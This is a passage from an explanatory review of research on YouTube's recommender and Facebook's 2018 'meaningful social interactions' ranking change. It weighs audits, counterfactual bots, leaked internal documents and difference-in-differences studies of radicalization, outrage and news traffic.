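Two studies examined Shorts, where viewers usually don't choose the next video. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election and simulated different watch times. The recommendations lost most of their connection to the topic after the first step and moved toward entertainment. In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) generated captions for important frames of each video and also found consistent drift, with different patterns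 for political and general topics.

This drift toward entertainment is almost the opposite of a political rabbit hole, though it could still narrow what people watch. The Learned Ranking Function had already launched on Shorts, so it could have contributed. But a myopic recommender that falls back on popular clips would also move toward entertainment, and a drift that appears after one video doesn't require a long horizon.

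### How a counterfactual bot works

Someone who watches a lot of betting tips may be seeking them out or watching what YouTube recommends. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing a real person's viewing with what the recommender would have shown them next (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023).

Consider again the man who moved from football highlights to betting tips. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose betting tips made up 30% of 60 videos he watched. Two new accounts watch the same 60 videos, so YouTube has the same history for both. The first then watches the next 60 videos that the man really watched, and 40% are betting tips. The second clicks YouTube's top suggestion 60 times, and only 25% of those videos are betting tips. The researchers subtract one from the other:

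his viewing − the recommender's path = 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points

The recommender on its own would have shown him less betting than he chose, so the 15-point difference counts in the study as his own taste. If the second account had reached 55%, the difference would be −15 points, and the recommender would have been pushing him toward betting more than his own choices were.

The real study measured partisanship instead of betting. It used the watch histories of 125 focal users, 93 of them from a group that watched a lot of far-right news. Bots followed three rules: take the top sidebar suggestion, a random sidebar suggestion, or a random homepage suggestion. All three led on average to less partisan videos than the users had watched. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. The estimated baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion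 and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where videos have a standard deviation of 0.08.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

This method is much better than an ordinary audit at determining what YouTube would show a person with a given history. But it can't detect user tampering that has already happened. Suppose recommendations gave the man his taste for betting the year before. Both accounts would start with a history that reflects it, the subtraction would still give 15 points, and the study would count the taste as entirely his own. The bots also went through several months' worth of viewing in two or three days, so the experiment could miss a strategy that worked over weeks of real time.

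### Randomizing what people see

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site that looked like YouTube. The first three experiments used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two recommendations took the same side as the last video and two opposed it, while in the slanted version three took the same side and one opposed it. Participants watched up to five videos, for about 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the policy before and after.

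The slanted version changed what people chose. Liberals picked liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives picked them 12 points less often. But it rarely changed opinions. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only reliable effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the third experiment. The tests could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so a large immediate shift is unlikely. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or didn't, and which one they watched had no detectable effect on their views.

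This is grade 3 evidence because the experiments varied the slant of the recommendations, not the horizon. Twenty-three minutes is also far shorter than the REINFORCE recommender's horizon. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of exposure or on a small susceptible group.

The experiments also didn't try provoking people with material from the other side. Liberals and conservatives always started with videos they were likely to agree with. One result from the first experiment hints that provocation would reduce watch time. Moderates who had to start with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less when the recommendations were slanted. The researchers suggest that these "moderates" actually leaned liberal and disliked what they were offered.

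Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment by Haroon's group on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges toward balanced news led people to watch more of it but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### The January 2019 change

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation, such as phony miracle cures, and of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In June, the company reported in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* that watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by more than half in the United States. By December, it had made over 30 changes and the average drop was 70%, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019). YouTube calculated the 70% by comparing four weeks in September and October with January, and counted only viewers who didn't subscribe to the video's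 channel.

For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected logged-out recommendations from more than 1,000 news and information channels every day from October 2018 to February 2020. They used a text classifier to estimate the share that promoted conspiracy theories. That share reached almost 10% in late 2018 and fell to about 3% by early June 2019. When they gave more weight to recommendations on popular videos, they found that the share had partly recovered by February 2020 and was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

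This makes it hard to learn about the horizon's effects from later data. YouTube never published the exact launch date of the REINFORCE recommender, which was probably between early 2017 and February 2019. So YouTube may have begun optimizing over several hours and then, within two years and possibly much sooner, started suppressing some of the videos that critics most feared it would promote. All the trained-account and counterfactual-bot studies came after both changes. If they find few extreme recommendations, that could be because the longer horizon never favored extreme videos or because YouTube filtered them out.

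Faddoul and colleagues started collecting data only in October 2018, possibly long after the launch, so we can't tell from their figures whether the launch made conspiracy videos more common. The surge in late 2018 therefore doesn't support the second explanation.

### Two readings of the evidence

Many researchers conclude that rabbit holes were rare and that people mostly watched extreme videos because they wanted to. Studies with different weaknesses support this conclusion. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the 2019 audit that found commenters moving to the Alt-right, later helped run the counterfactual-bot study. He summed up the later result by writing, "If you randomly follow the algorithm, you probably would consume less radical content" (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). Some of the evidence also predates YouTube's change. Three of the four years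 in the large browsing panel came before it, and the panel's sessions showed no drift toward the extremes.

Alternatively, the studies may have come too late or measured the wrong thing. Only the panel and the comment data reach back far enough, and neither includes the recommendations people got at the time. The two panels and the counterfactual bots also leave out phones, and in data that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite, about twice as many people visited YouTube on a phone as on a desktop. Most of the studies measure what people watched or what YouTube offered them, which can change without any change in taste. Nearly all concentrate on politics, and none could have detected it if optimizing over a longer horizon had turned casual football fans into regular gamblers.

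The evidence better supports the first reading on whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to political extremes. Since 2019, they have rarely done so for ordinary desktop viewers. The evidence for the years just before that is thinner, but it also counts against a large effect on the average viewer. The second reading is right about the optimization horizon, because no outside study compared a recommender that optimizes over a longer horizon with one that doesn't.

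### What a before-and-after comparison could still show

Researchers could still compare YouTube before and after the REINFORCE launch, though the result would be only grade 4 evidence. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) used a method they could follow in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*. The team counted how often people shared YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around January 25, 2019, projected the earlier trend forward, and compared it with actual sharing. Sharing of conspiracy videos declined on both sites relative to the trend, but sharing of other videos from conspiracy-oriented channels went up on Reddit.

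The same method, called an interrupted time series, could use weekly data from before and after the launch:

outcome = a + b × week + c × (0 before launch, 1 after) + d × weeks since launch

Here b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. A recommender that got better at finding what people already liked should mostly raise c. If it gradually changed their tastes, the effect should appear in d. Creators who adapt to the new system would also affect d, so the outcome should be something people do away from YouTube. The large browsing panel recorded visits to other websites, which means researchers could test whether heavy YouTube users began visiting more betting sites, for example, after the launch, with people who hardly used YouTube as the comparison. Betting is also a better subject than conspiracy theories because the 2019 rules did not target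 it.

Outside researchers would need the launch date, which YouTube could easily supply. Without it, searching two years of weekly data for a break means about 100 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about five would look significant by chance.

The 2019 change began in the United States in January and expanded to Britain in August, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Expands New "Borderline Content"-Hunting Algorithm To The U.K* (2019). By December YouTube was extending it to Ireland, South Africa, Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain, as Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On 'Borderline' Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* reported. British viewers therefore presumably had the longer-horizon recommender without the full filter for about seven months. Viewing records from those months could show how much the filter contributed to the milder results found later, though not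 what a myopic recommender would have done. The records would be most useful for videos made in Britain, because Tubefilter describes the first version of the filter as screening videos uploaded in the United States.

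## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the company's own tests

Google's engineers published how YouTube's recommender worked, but outsiders had to study its effects on viewers. Facebook published much less about its methods. In 2021, however, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large set of internal documents to Congress and the US securities regulator, and 17 news organizations obtained redacted copies. The documents became known as the Facebook Papers, and some of them concern a January 2018 change to Facebook's main feed. The feed began to favor posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), measured as a weighted count of likes, comments, reshares and similar acts.

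### Why Facebook changed the feed

People commented, liked and reshared less in 2017 than before, and had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on the documents, reports that employees feared users might eventually leave altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

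In public, the company talked about well-being. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), a December post, described the site's purpose as meaningful interactions with friends and family and linked relationships to health and happiness. The next month, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the change would be good for users and the business in the long run.

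These motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them, which is the optimistic argument about long horizons applied to a whole company.

### How Facebook scored a post

The News Feed team settled on the new goal in November 2017 and had a first version by the end of December, according to Metz's CNN report on the documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. To choose the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

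Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. It used the results to predict how many original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflected what made people post more as well as what they said they valued.

The table shows some of the weights that Metz reports for early 2018 alongside weights for late 2020. The later weights come from an internal document cited in Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), a report on Meta's role in the war in northern Ethiopia.

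| Interaction | First half of 2018 | Second half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| "Love" reaction | 5 | 2 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1.5 |
| "Significant" reshare | 30 | 1.5 |
| "Significant" comment | 30 | 15 |

In 2018 Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. One employee later complained of "arbitrary-feeling-choices of weights and thresholds".

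Facebook used the weights in two ways. As a metric, MSI counted interactions that had already happened, and employees judged experiments by it. For ranking, the system had to forecast the interactions before it showed anyone the post. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, pieced together this formula from the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions:

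score = closeness × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

Apart from the closeness term, this is the same kind of formula that Instagram and X use, with a predicted chance (p) and a weight (w) for each response.

Suppose one friend posts a photo of her new puppy, and another posts a complaint that the town is closing a road to cars. The chances below are invented, and closeness is 1 for both.

| | Like | Reaction | Significant comment | Significant reshare | 2018 score | Late 2020 score |
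|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 30% | 10% (love) | 2% | 0% | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Road complaint | 5% | 8% (angry) | 5% | 1% | 2.25 | 0.82 |

The puppy post would get more than twice as many responses as the parking complaint, but the complaint would score 61% higher under the 2018 weights. "So cute!" is too short to count as a significant comment, while a paragraph about parking easily qualifies and earns 30 points, whether it is hostile or kind.

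The later weights nearly close the gap, because angry reactions now add nothing to a post's score and reshares add very little. But comments make up 92% of the complaint's remaining score. Narayanan suggests that posts designed to start arguments in the comments may even have done better after Facebook cut the weight on reshares, though he says nobody can be sure without more documents. By late 2020 Facebook had stopped counting some comments, including single characters, comments that the commenter deleted the same day, and comments by anyone who had already commented 250 times that day. Amnesty International points out that none of these exclusions dealt with comments that incite hatred.

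The closeness term should have limited the reach of the angriest public content. If a stranger had written the complaint, it would have scored only 0.68 in 2018, well below the puppy post. But an employee noted in 2019 that the metric treated a page's post that a friend had reshared like the friend's own post. A page could therefore avoid much of the penalty if people's friends reshared its posts.

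### How much the angry reaction mattered

The weight on the angry reaction became the best-known detail of the formula after Merrill and Oremus (2021) described it in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline misled readers, since Facebook had given all the new emoji reactions the same weight.

Merrill and Oremus report 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points per emoji reaction and one per like, anger would contribute about 2 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion, so anger would be a small share of the total. Anger could still dominate the score of a particular post, and Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic political posts.

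Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions to 4 in 2018 and later to 1.5. In 2019 it dropped a plan to give some reactions lower weights than others worldwide. It set the angry reaction's weight to 0 in September 2020, after staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", according to Metz.

After Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, company data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. This change may not explain all of the improvement, because Facebook also raised the weights for "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments in the same round of changes. Still, if rewarding anger had been making people use Facebook more, removing the reward should eventually have reduced their activity. The documents described by Merrill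 and Oremus show no such drop, though a slow effect might take longer to appear than the data scientists waited.

Some problems had simpler causes than those the theory of manipulation describes. Facebook wanted people to try live video, so it gave live videos a weight of up to 600, which helped several low-quality ones spread extremely fast. In 2019 a data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. When Facebook halved the score of a harmful post to push it down the feed, a post with a score that high stayed at the top.

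### Whether this was a longer horizon

The change gave the recommender a new objective, but most of the change was unrelated to a longer horizon. Its parts fit the three senses of "long-term" that companies use as follows.

| Part of the change | Sense of "long-term" |
|---|---|
| Predicted likes, comments and reshares | None, since they are immediate responses |
| Multiplier for closeness | None in training, though designers hoped for long-term satisfaction |
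| Weights based on what makes people post more | Effects through other people |
| Downstream MSI | Effects through other people |
| Judging the change by daily use | Long-run selection |

The table doesn't include credit for longer-term outcomes. In Narayanan's reconstruction, the system predicts how a viewer will respond to one post. It doesn't add up what she will do on later visits, and it doesn't use reinforcement learning. Narayanan interprets the closeness multiplier as a manual attempt to increase long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm couldn't measure. Because engineers set the multiplier, it doesn't reward the system for changing users.

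Facebook did carry out long-run selection, through an outer loop that adjusted the ranking objective country by country according to how often people used the app. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

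This loop sometimes worked against what users said they wanted. Facebook surveyed people on whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the bad ones. According to Narayanan, the first version reduced objectionable content but also made people open the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker one.

Downstream MSI is the part that most resembles looking ahead. It predicted whether people would comment on or share a post as it passed down a chain of reshares, and raised the post's rank accordingly. Suppose the road complaint has a 1% chance of a reshare, and each reshare would bring another 150 points of interaction from other people. A simple version of the model would add 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 points, raising the 2018 score from 2.25 to 3.75, even if the viewer never thought about the post again.

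That makes downstream MSI a poor test of the theory of user tampering. The system gains by finding people who will reshare a post. It would also earn points if the viewer became more combative and reshared more next month, but a forecast for one post doesn't include those points. Retraining complicates this a little. How far a post travels depends on what the feed shows the sharer's friends, so a retrained forecast can come to include the system's own later behavior, as Carroll and colleagues showed for predictions of session length. But the forecast would still cover only the chain of reshares it was trained to predict.

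### What Facebook's researchers found

In November 2018 a researcher wrote a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" Links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the posts containing them drew more negative comments. This is only a correlation, since an upsetting story may attract both clicks and angry comments however a feed ranks it. The researcher compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term value isn't worth the long-term harm. This criticism was that the system was too shortsighted, the opposite of what the theory of long-horizon manipulation would suggest.

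Other researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In an August 2019 memo quoted in Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity*, a former employee blamed "virality, recommendations, and optimizing for engagement" for much of the hate speech and misinformation on the company's apps. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they were changing what they posted.

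In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. According to a 2019 note, however, MSI improved how people rated the content they saw, because links reshared by friends had displaced links from pages.

A 2019 experiment is more informative than the memos. Facebook limited how far posts could spread through reshares, and the employee in charge reported that this reduced a range of harms, including messages that called for violence. MSI fell, but other core engagement measures didn't change. The employee explained that any reduction in sharing lowers MSI because of how Facebook defined it, and suggested that the company might have to change the metric to adopt the limit. This is fairly good evidence that the weight on sharing was spreading harmful posts, and that Facebook could have reduced it without a large drop in use, at least over the period it tested.

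Facebook's data scientists then turned to downstream MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report that early tests on political and health content reduced the spread of false information, and that Facebook removed the model for those two categories in the spring of 2020. They don't report how large the reduction was.

An undated internal announcement, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a plan to test the removal on all content. It was to cover most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk of violence, apart from the United States. It would last a month and involve 4% of users, with 1% in a control group and 3% spread across three test conditions:

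- a speed limit on posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares
- lower ranking for posts that are two or more reshares away from the original
- no downstream model for any content

Facebook had a practical reason to include all content. Removing the model for political posts alone left much of the problem in place, because the classifier for political posts missed many of them in at-risk countries. The team planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and the number of sessions, among other outcomes.

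The experiment's results do not seem to have become public, and a test of this size would probably understate the effect of a full launch anyway. Suppose each reshare leads on average to 0.9 further reshares, so that a chain contains 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 reshares. If a ranking change lowers that average to 0.8, the total drops to five. But when only 1% of users get the change, almost everyone who might pass the post on still has the old ranking, so the chain stays close to ten. The test would show users resharing about 11% less, when a full launch would cut reshares by half. In January 2020, an employee similarly wrote that a planned change to the metric could have large network effects because it acted directly on "the reshare virality multipliers".

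All these tests are grade 3 evidence at best. They measured what people saw and how much they used Facebook, but not what people believed.

Facebook knew how to test for lasting changes. Merrill and Oremus describe experiments in which Facebook showed people more posts from some randomly chosen friends, stopped, and then checked whether the pairs kept communicating. One researcher hypothesized that Facebook could make relationships closer this way. This design would come close to the ideal test of manipulation if it randomized the optimization horizon and ended with a survey.

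### Why Facebook didn't remove the model everywhere

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing the downstream boost more widely. Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. In a memo about the meeting, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company could "go broad", and that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

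It would be hard for almost any limit on reshares to pass that test, since MSI counts reshares and the comments they attract. One employee had already written that "it's hard to get something shipped if it regresses MSI". By then the ranking team had concluded that MSI was no longer a good way to increase sessions. So Facebook seems to have kept using MSI as a proxy for long-run use after the link between them had weakened. A company carefully maximizing return visits would have had less reason to protect MSI.

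Haugen told the Senate that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020", according to Good Morning America. Her account broadly matches the memo, but omits his openness to testing and its removal for political and health content that spring.

### What Facebook said in reply

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. He was responding to a stronger claim than the one in the memos, which was mostly that the change made existing problems worse. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said people will exploit any optimization and Facebook had a team to deal with this. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook already ranked posts partly by likes, comments and shares. She also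 said the company had tested three strengths of the new formula before launch.

Meta (2023) gave its fullest defense in written answers to the Senate, stating that the 2018 change had reduced time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. The company said it had accepted the loss because good experiences are good for business in the long term. Hagey and Horwitz also report that time on the platform fell. Metz, however, cites an internal note that credits MSI with an increase in the time people spent looking at their feeds in 2018. Both could be true if people watched fewer videos elsewhere on Facebook, or if the figures cover different months. The drop in hours is evidence against Facebook simply maximizing time. But a company that cared only about keeping its users for years might make the same trade, so the drop is weak evidence about whether well-being was the main motive.

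Zuckerberg told investors in October 2021 that journalists had used leaked documents selectively "to paint a false picture of our company", according to Democracy Now! He had a reason to say so, but selection is a real problem. Kissane notes in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* that leaks naturally favor material that contradicts a company's public statements, and that excerpts leave out context and probably dissent. The ranking documents that Gizmodo published are also incomplete. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin explain in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that two parts of a five-part series on MSI are missing because they contained sensitive information about Meta.

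Published accounts also differ in small ways. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP to an event, whereas Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a basic reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP. In Amnesty International's version of Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg didn't think Facebook "should" go broad, while in Hagey and Horwitz's version the word is "could". These differences don't affect the main facts. Facebook confirmed to the Post that the angry reaction's weight was zero, and its replies mostly dispute what the documents mean. The missing test results are a bigger problem, because a memo mentions "proven effects" without numbers, so outsiders can't judge how large the effects were.

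### What became of the metric

In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The tests went further than removing downstream MSI, because they also reduced the weight given to the viewer's own response.

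Ravi Iyer, who worked on Facebook's effects on society for more than four years, writes in *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* that, after many internal studies, the company eventually stopped optimizing political content for comments and reshares and reduced their effect for all content. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023) go further in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, recommending that platforms stop optimizing for comments, shares or time spent wherever conflict could turn violent.

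It is unclear how much of its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric Meta still uses. Senator Chris Coons asked the company how it measured these interactions and whether it had compared the metric with engagement or growth. Meta replied in 2023 but answered neither question. It later described the feed as a mix of posts from friends, groups and pages and recommended posts from people the user may not know. In the 2018 formula, an interaction between strangers kept only 30% of its points.

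## What publishers, parties and users did after Facebook's change

While Facebook ran its own tests, publishers and political parties told the company that the new formula was changing what they posted. Outsiders can check part of this because the publishers' and parties' pages are public. Some outside studies also offer evidence on whether the feed changed its users or mainly changed the people who write for them.

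### Complaints from BuzzFeed and political parties

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were going viral. His example was an article listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", as Hagey and Horwitz report. BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook and had just lost some of it, so it had its own reasons to object.

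Political parties said much the same. In an April 2019 report by two Facebook researchers, a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, checked the Polish claims against public data for a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. That supports what the parties said about their incentives, but the behavior of the two largest parties fits their claims less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already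 turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere. Facebook's researchers also didn't name the party that went to 80% negative posts, so it may have been neither of these.

### Publishers' traffic and difference-in-differences

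Traffic to BuzzFeed fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to Comscore figures that Hagey and Horwitz cite. ABC News lost 12%, Breitbart 46% and the local news site Topix 53%. These before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of Facebook's change from a slow news season or a decline that had already begun.

Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, dealt with this by using Twitter as a comparison. They tracked how many visits Facebook and Twitter sent to 136 news sites each month from October 2017 to March 2018. If people simply lost interest in the news, visits from both should fall. The method is called difference-in-differences, and it works like this with invented numbers. Suppose Facebook's visits to a site fall from 1,000 a day to 774, while Twitter's fall from 200 to 180. The estimated effect is

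(774 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (180 ÷ 200) = 0.774 ÷ 0.90 = 0.86

Facebook's visits fell by 23%, but Twitter's also fell by 10%, which suggests that some of Facebook's drop would have happened without its change. The change caused an estimated 14% drop.

Chiou and Tucker did find a 14% drop, but it came after Facebook began demoting "engagement bait" (posts that openly ask people to like, share or vote) on December 18, 2017, about six weeks before the MSI change took effect. After the MSI change, visits from Facebook fell by only another 4% relative to Twitter, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 19% fall to a 14% rise, so the study doesn't rule out a loss as large as BuzzFeed's. But anyone who compared November with February would have attributed the combined effect of both changes to the MSI change.

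The method assumes that visits from Facebook and Twitter would have changed in the same proportion if Facebook had not changed its feed. Chiou and Tucker tested this by comparing October with November, before either change, and found that visits from Facebook fell by about 20% relative to visits from Twitter. They were reassured that this fall wasn't statistically significant, but it is larger than the 14% effect they attribute to the engagement-bait rule, which is significant only at the 10% level. Two months of earlier data are too few to establish that the two trends were parallel.

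The details of the December result suggest that publishers adapt quickly. The drop was concentrated in the newest quarter of sites, where it was about 37%. Sites that were good at attracting search traffic seemed to recover by January, perhaps because they replaced engagement bait with something equally effective.

### Republican pages and the 2018 election

Political scientists Kevin Reuning, Anne Whitesell and Lee Hannah studied the Facebook pages of county parties across the United States. *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (Kissell, 2022) gives these totals for how often people shared the parties' posts.

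| Local parties | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |

Shares grew about three times as much on Republican pages as on Democratic pages (difference-in-differences, 11.2 ÷ 3.6). More frequent posting doesn't explain the gap, since Democratic parties posted more often.

The engagement-bait rule is an unlikely explanation because it came before both periods. The MSI change is also an imperfect explanation because it took effect in late January 2018 and so covered most of the first period as well as the second. In the researchers' model, the break came in the fall of 2018, more than half a year after the launch and during the midterm election campaign. The MSI change could have had a delayed effect if parties needed time to learn what worked or if Facebook adjusted the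 formula later. Meta called the finding "implausible" and pointed to a divisive election cycle, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

Two facts count against a simple election effect. The researchers found no similar jump on Twitter, and the Republican advantage persisted in the first half of 2019, after the campaign. However, the midterms also gave Democrats control of the House, which could have kept local Republicans agitated for months, and those Republicans may have preferred Facebook to Twitter. Reuning said nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. Comparing counties with and without close races would be a further check, since an election effect should be larger where races were close.

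### Whether engagement and anger rose

Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, used Facebook's counts of how Americans interacted with links to 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. They fitted each measure with straight lines and estimated from the data when the trend changed, rather than choosing the dates in advance. Engagement fell during 2017, rose from early 2018 and fell abruptly in early 2020. The 2018 change coincides with the MSI change, and the 2020 change with Facebook's reported reduction of the boost for reshares.

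Views of links to other kinds of sites followed a similar path, so the cause was probably not specific to news. But Facebook introduced MSI because engagement was unusually low, so it might have partly recovered anyway. The second turn coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The researchers also measured the political distance between the news sites that conservatives and liberals clicked on. It widened at both turning points, although engagement rose at the first and fell at the second. If rewarding engagement simply drove people apart, the distance should have narrowed in 2020. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that it may have widened because cutting the weight on reshares made comments relatively more important. People with strong political views comment much more than moderates do, but the difference is smaller for reshares, so the change could have favored content those users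 liked.

The gap widened in 2018, then gradually narrowed until early 2020. If the feed had been steadily pushing people apart, the gap should have kept growing. This is only weak evidence against a slow shift in preferences, because the data are monthly totals, which can't show whether the same people changed what they read or different people were clicking.

The evidence on anger is well known but limited. According to data from the tracking company NewsWhip in Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019), engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. "Angry" was the most common reaction to political content, and Fox News got nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher. Nieman Lab gives no matching figures for reactions before the change, so the data don't establish that anger increased.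 The most-shared story of early 2019 was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. Its headline included the phrase "in our area" without naming the area, which probably led people all over the country to share it.

*Negativity vs. Incivility* (Kim, 2026) covers a longer period, with 13 years of posts from 1,493 partisan American pages. Negative posts drew more angry reactions but fewer likes, "love" reactions and shares, and the link between negativity and most kinds of engagement weakened over time. Uncivil posts got more engagement on several measures, and this advantage stayed fairly stable. These results don't fit well with the idea that Facebook increasingly rewarded negativity with engagement, though a long downward trend could include a temporary rise after 2018. They also suggest that researchers should separate criticism from insults. The Polish party's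 figure of 80% negative posts doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, is the only one of these outside studies that tries to measure a change in users' politics. It applies difference-in-differences to surveys from before and after the MSI change, comparing people in Italy who used the internet to form opinions with those who didn't, and Facebook users in the United States with everyone else there. It concludes that the change contributed to more extreme views and more hostility between political camps. But Italy held a general election in March 2018, weeks after the change, and the campaign may have affected the two Italian groups differently.

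Their mathematical model shows how the clicks of left- and right-leaning users can diverge without long-horizon optimization. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight on interaction. People with more extreme views are more likely to interact, so a higher η moves the items they prefer up the ranking. The ranking is based only on past behavior and is not optimized to change users.

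### When Facebook cut back on news

In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would test showing less political content, and in 2022 it extended the policy to users worldwide. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025. It compares them with posts from 21 pages that had little to do with news, including Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

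Reactions per news post fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. The news organizations didn't post less. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, so the parallel-trends assumption has much better support here than in the study of 2018 traffic. The biggest drops happened around the time of announced changes. For example, average reactions fell from 1,793 to 1,185 around April 2022 and from 845 to 520 around June 2023.

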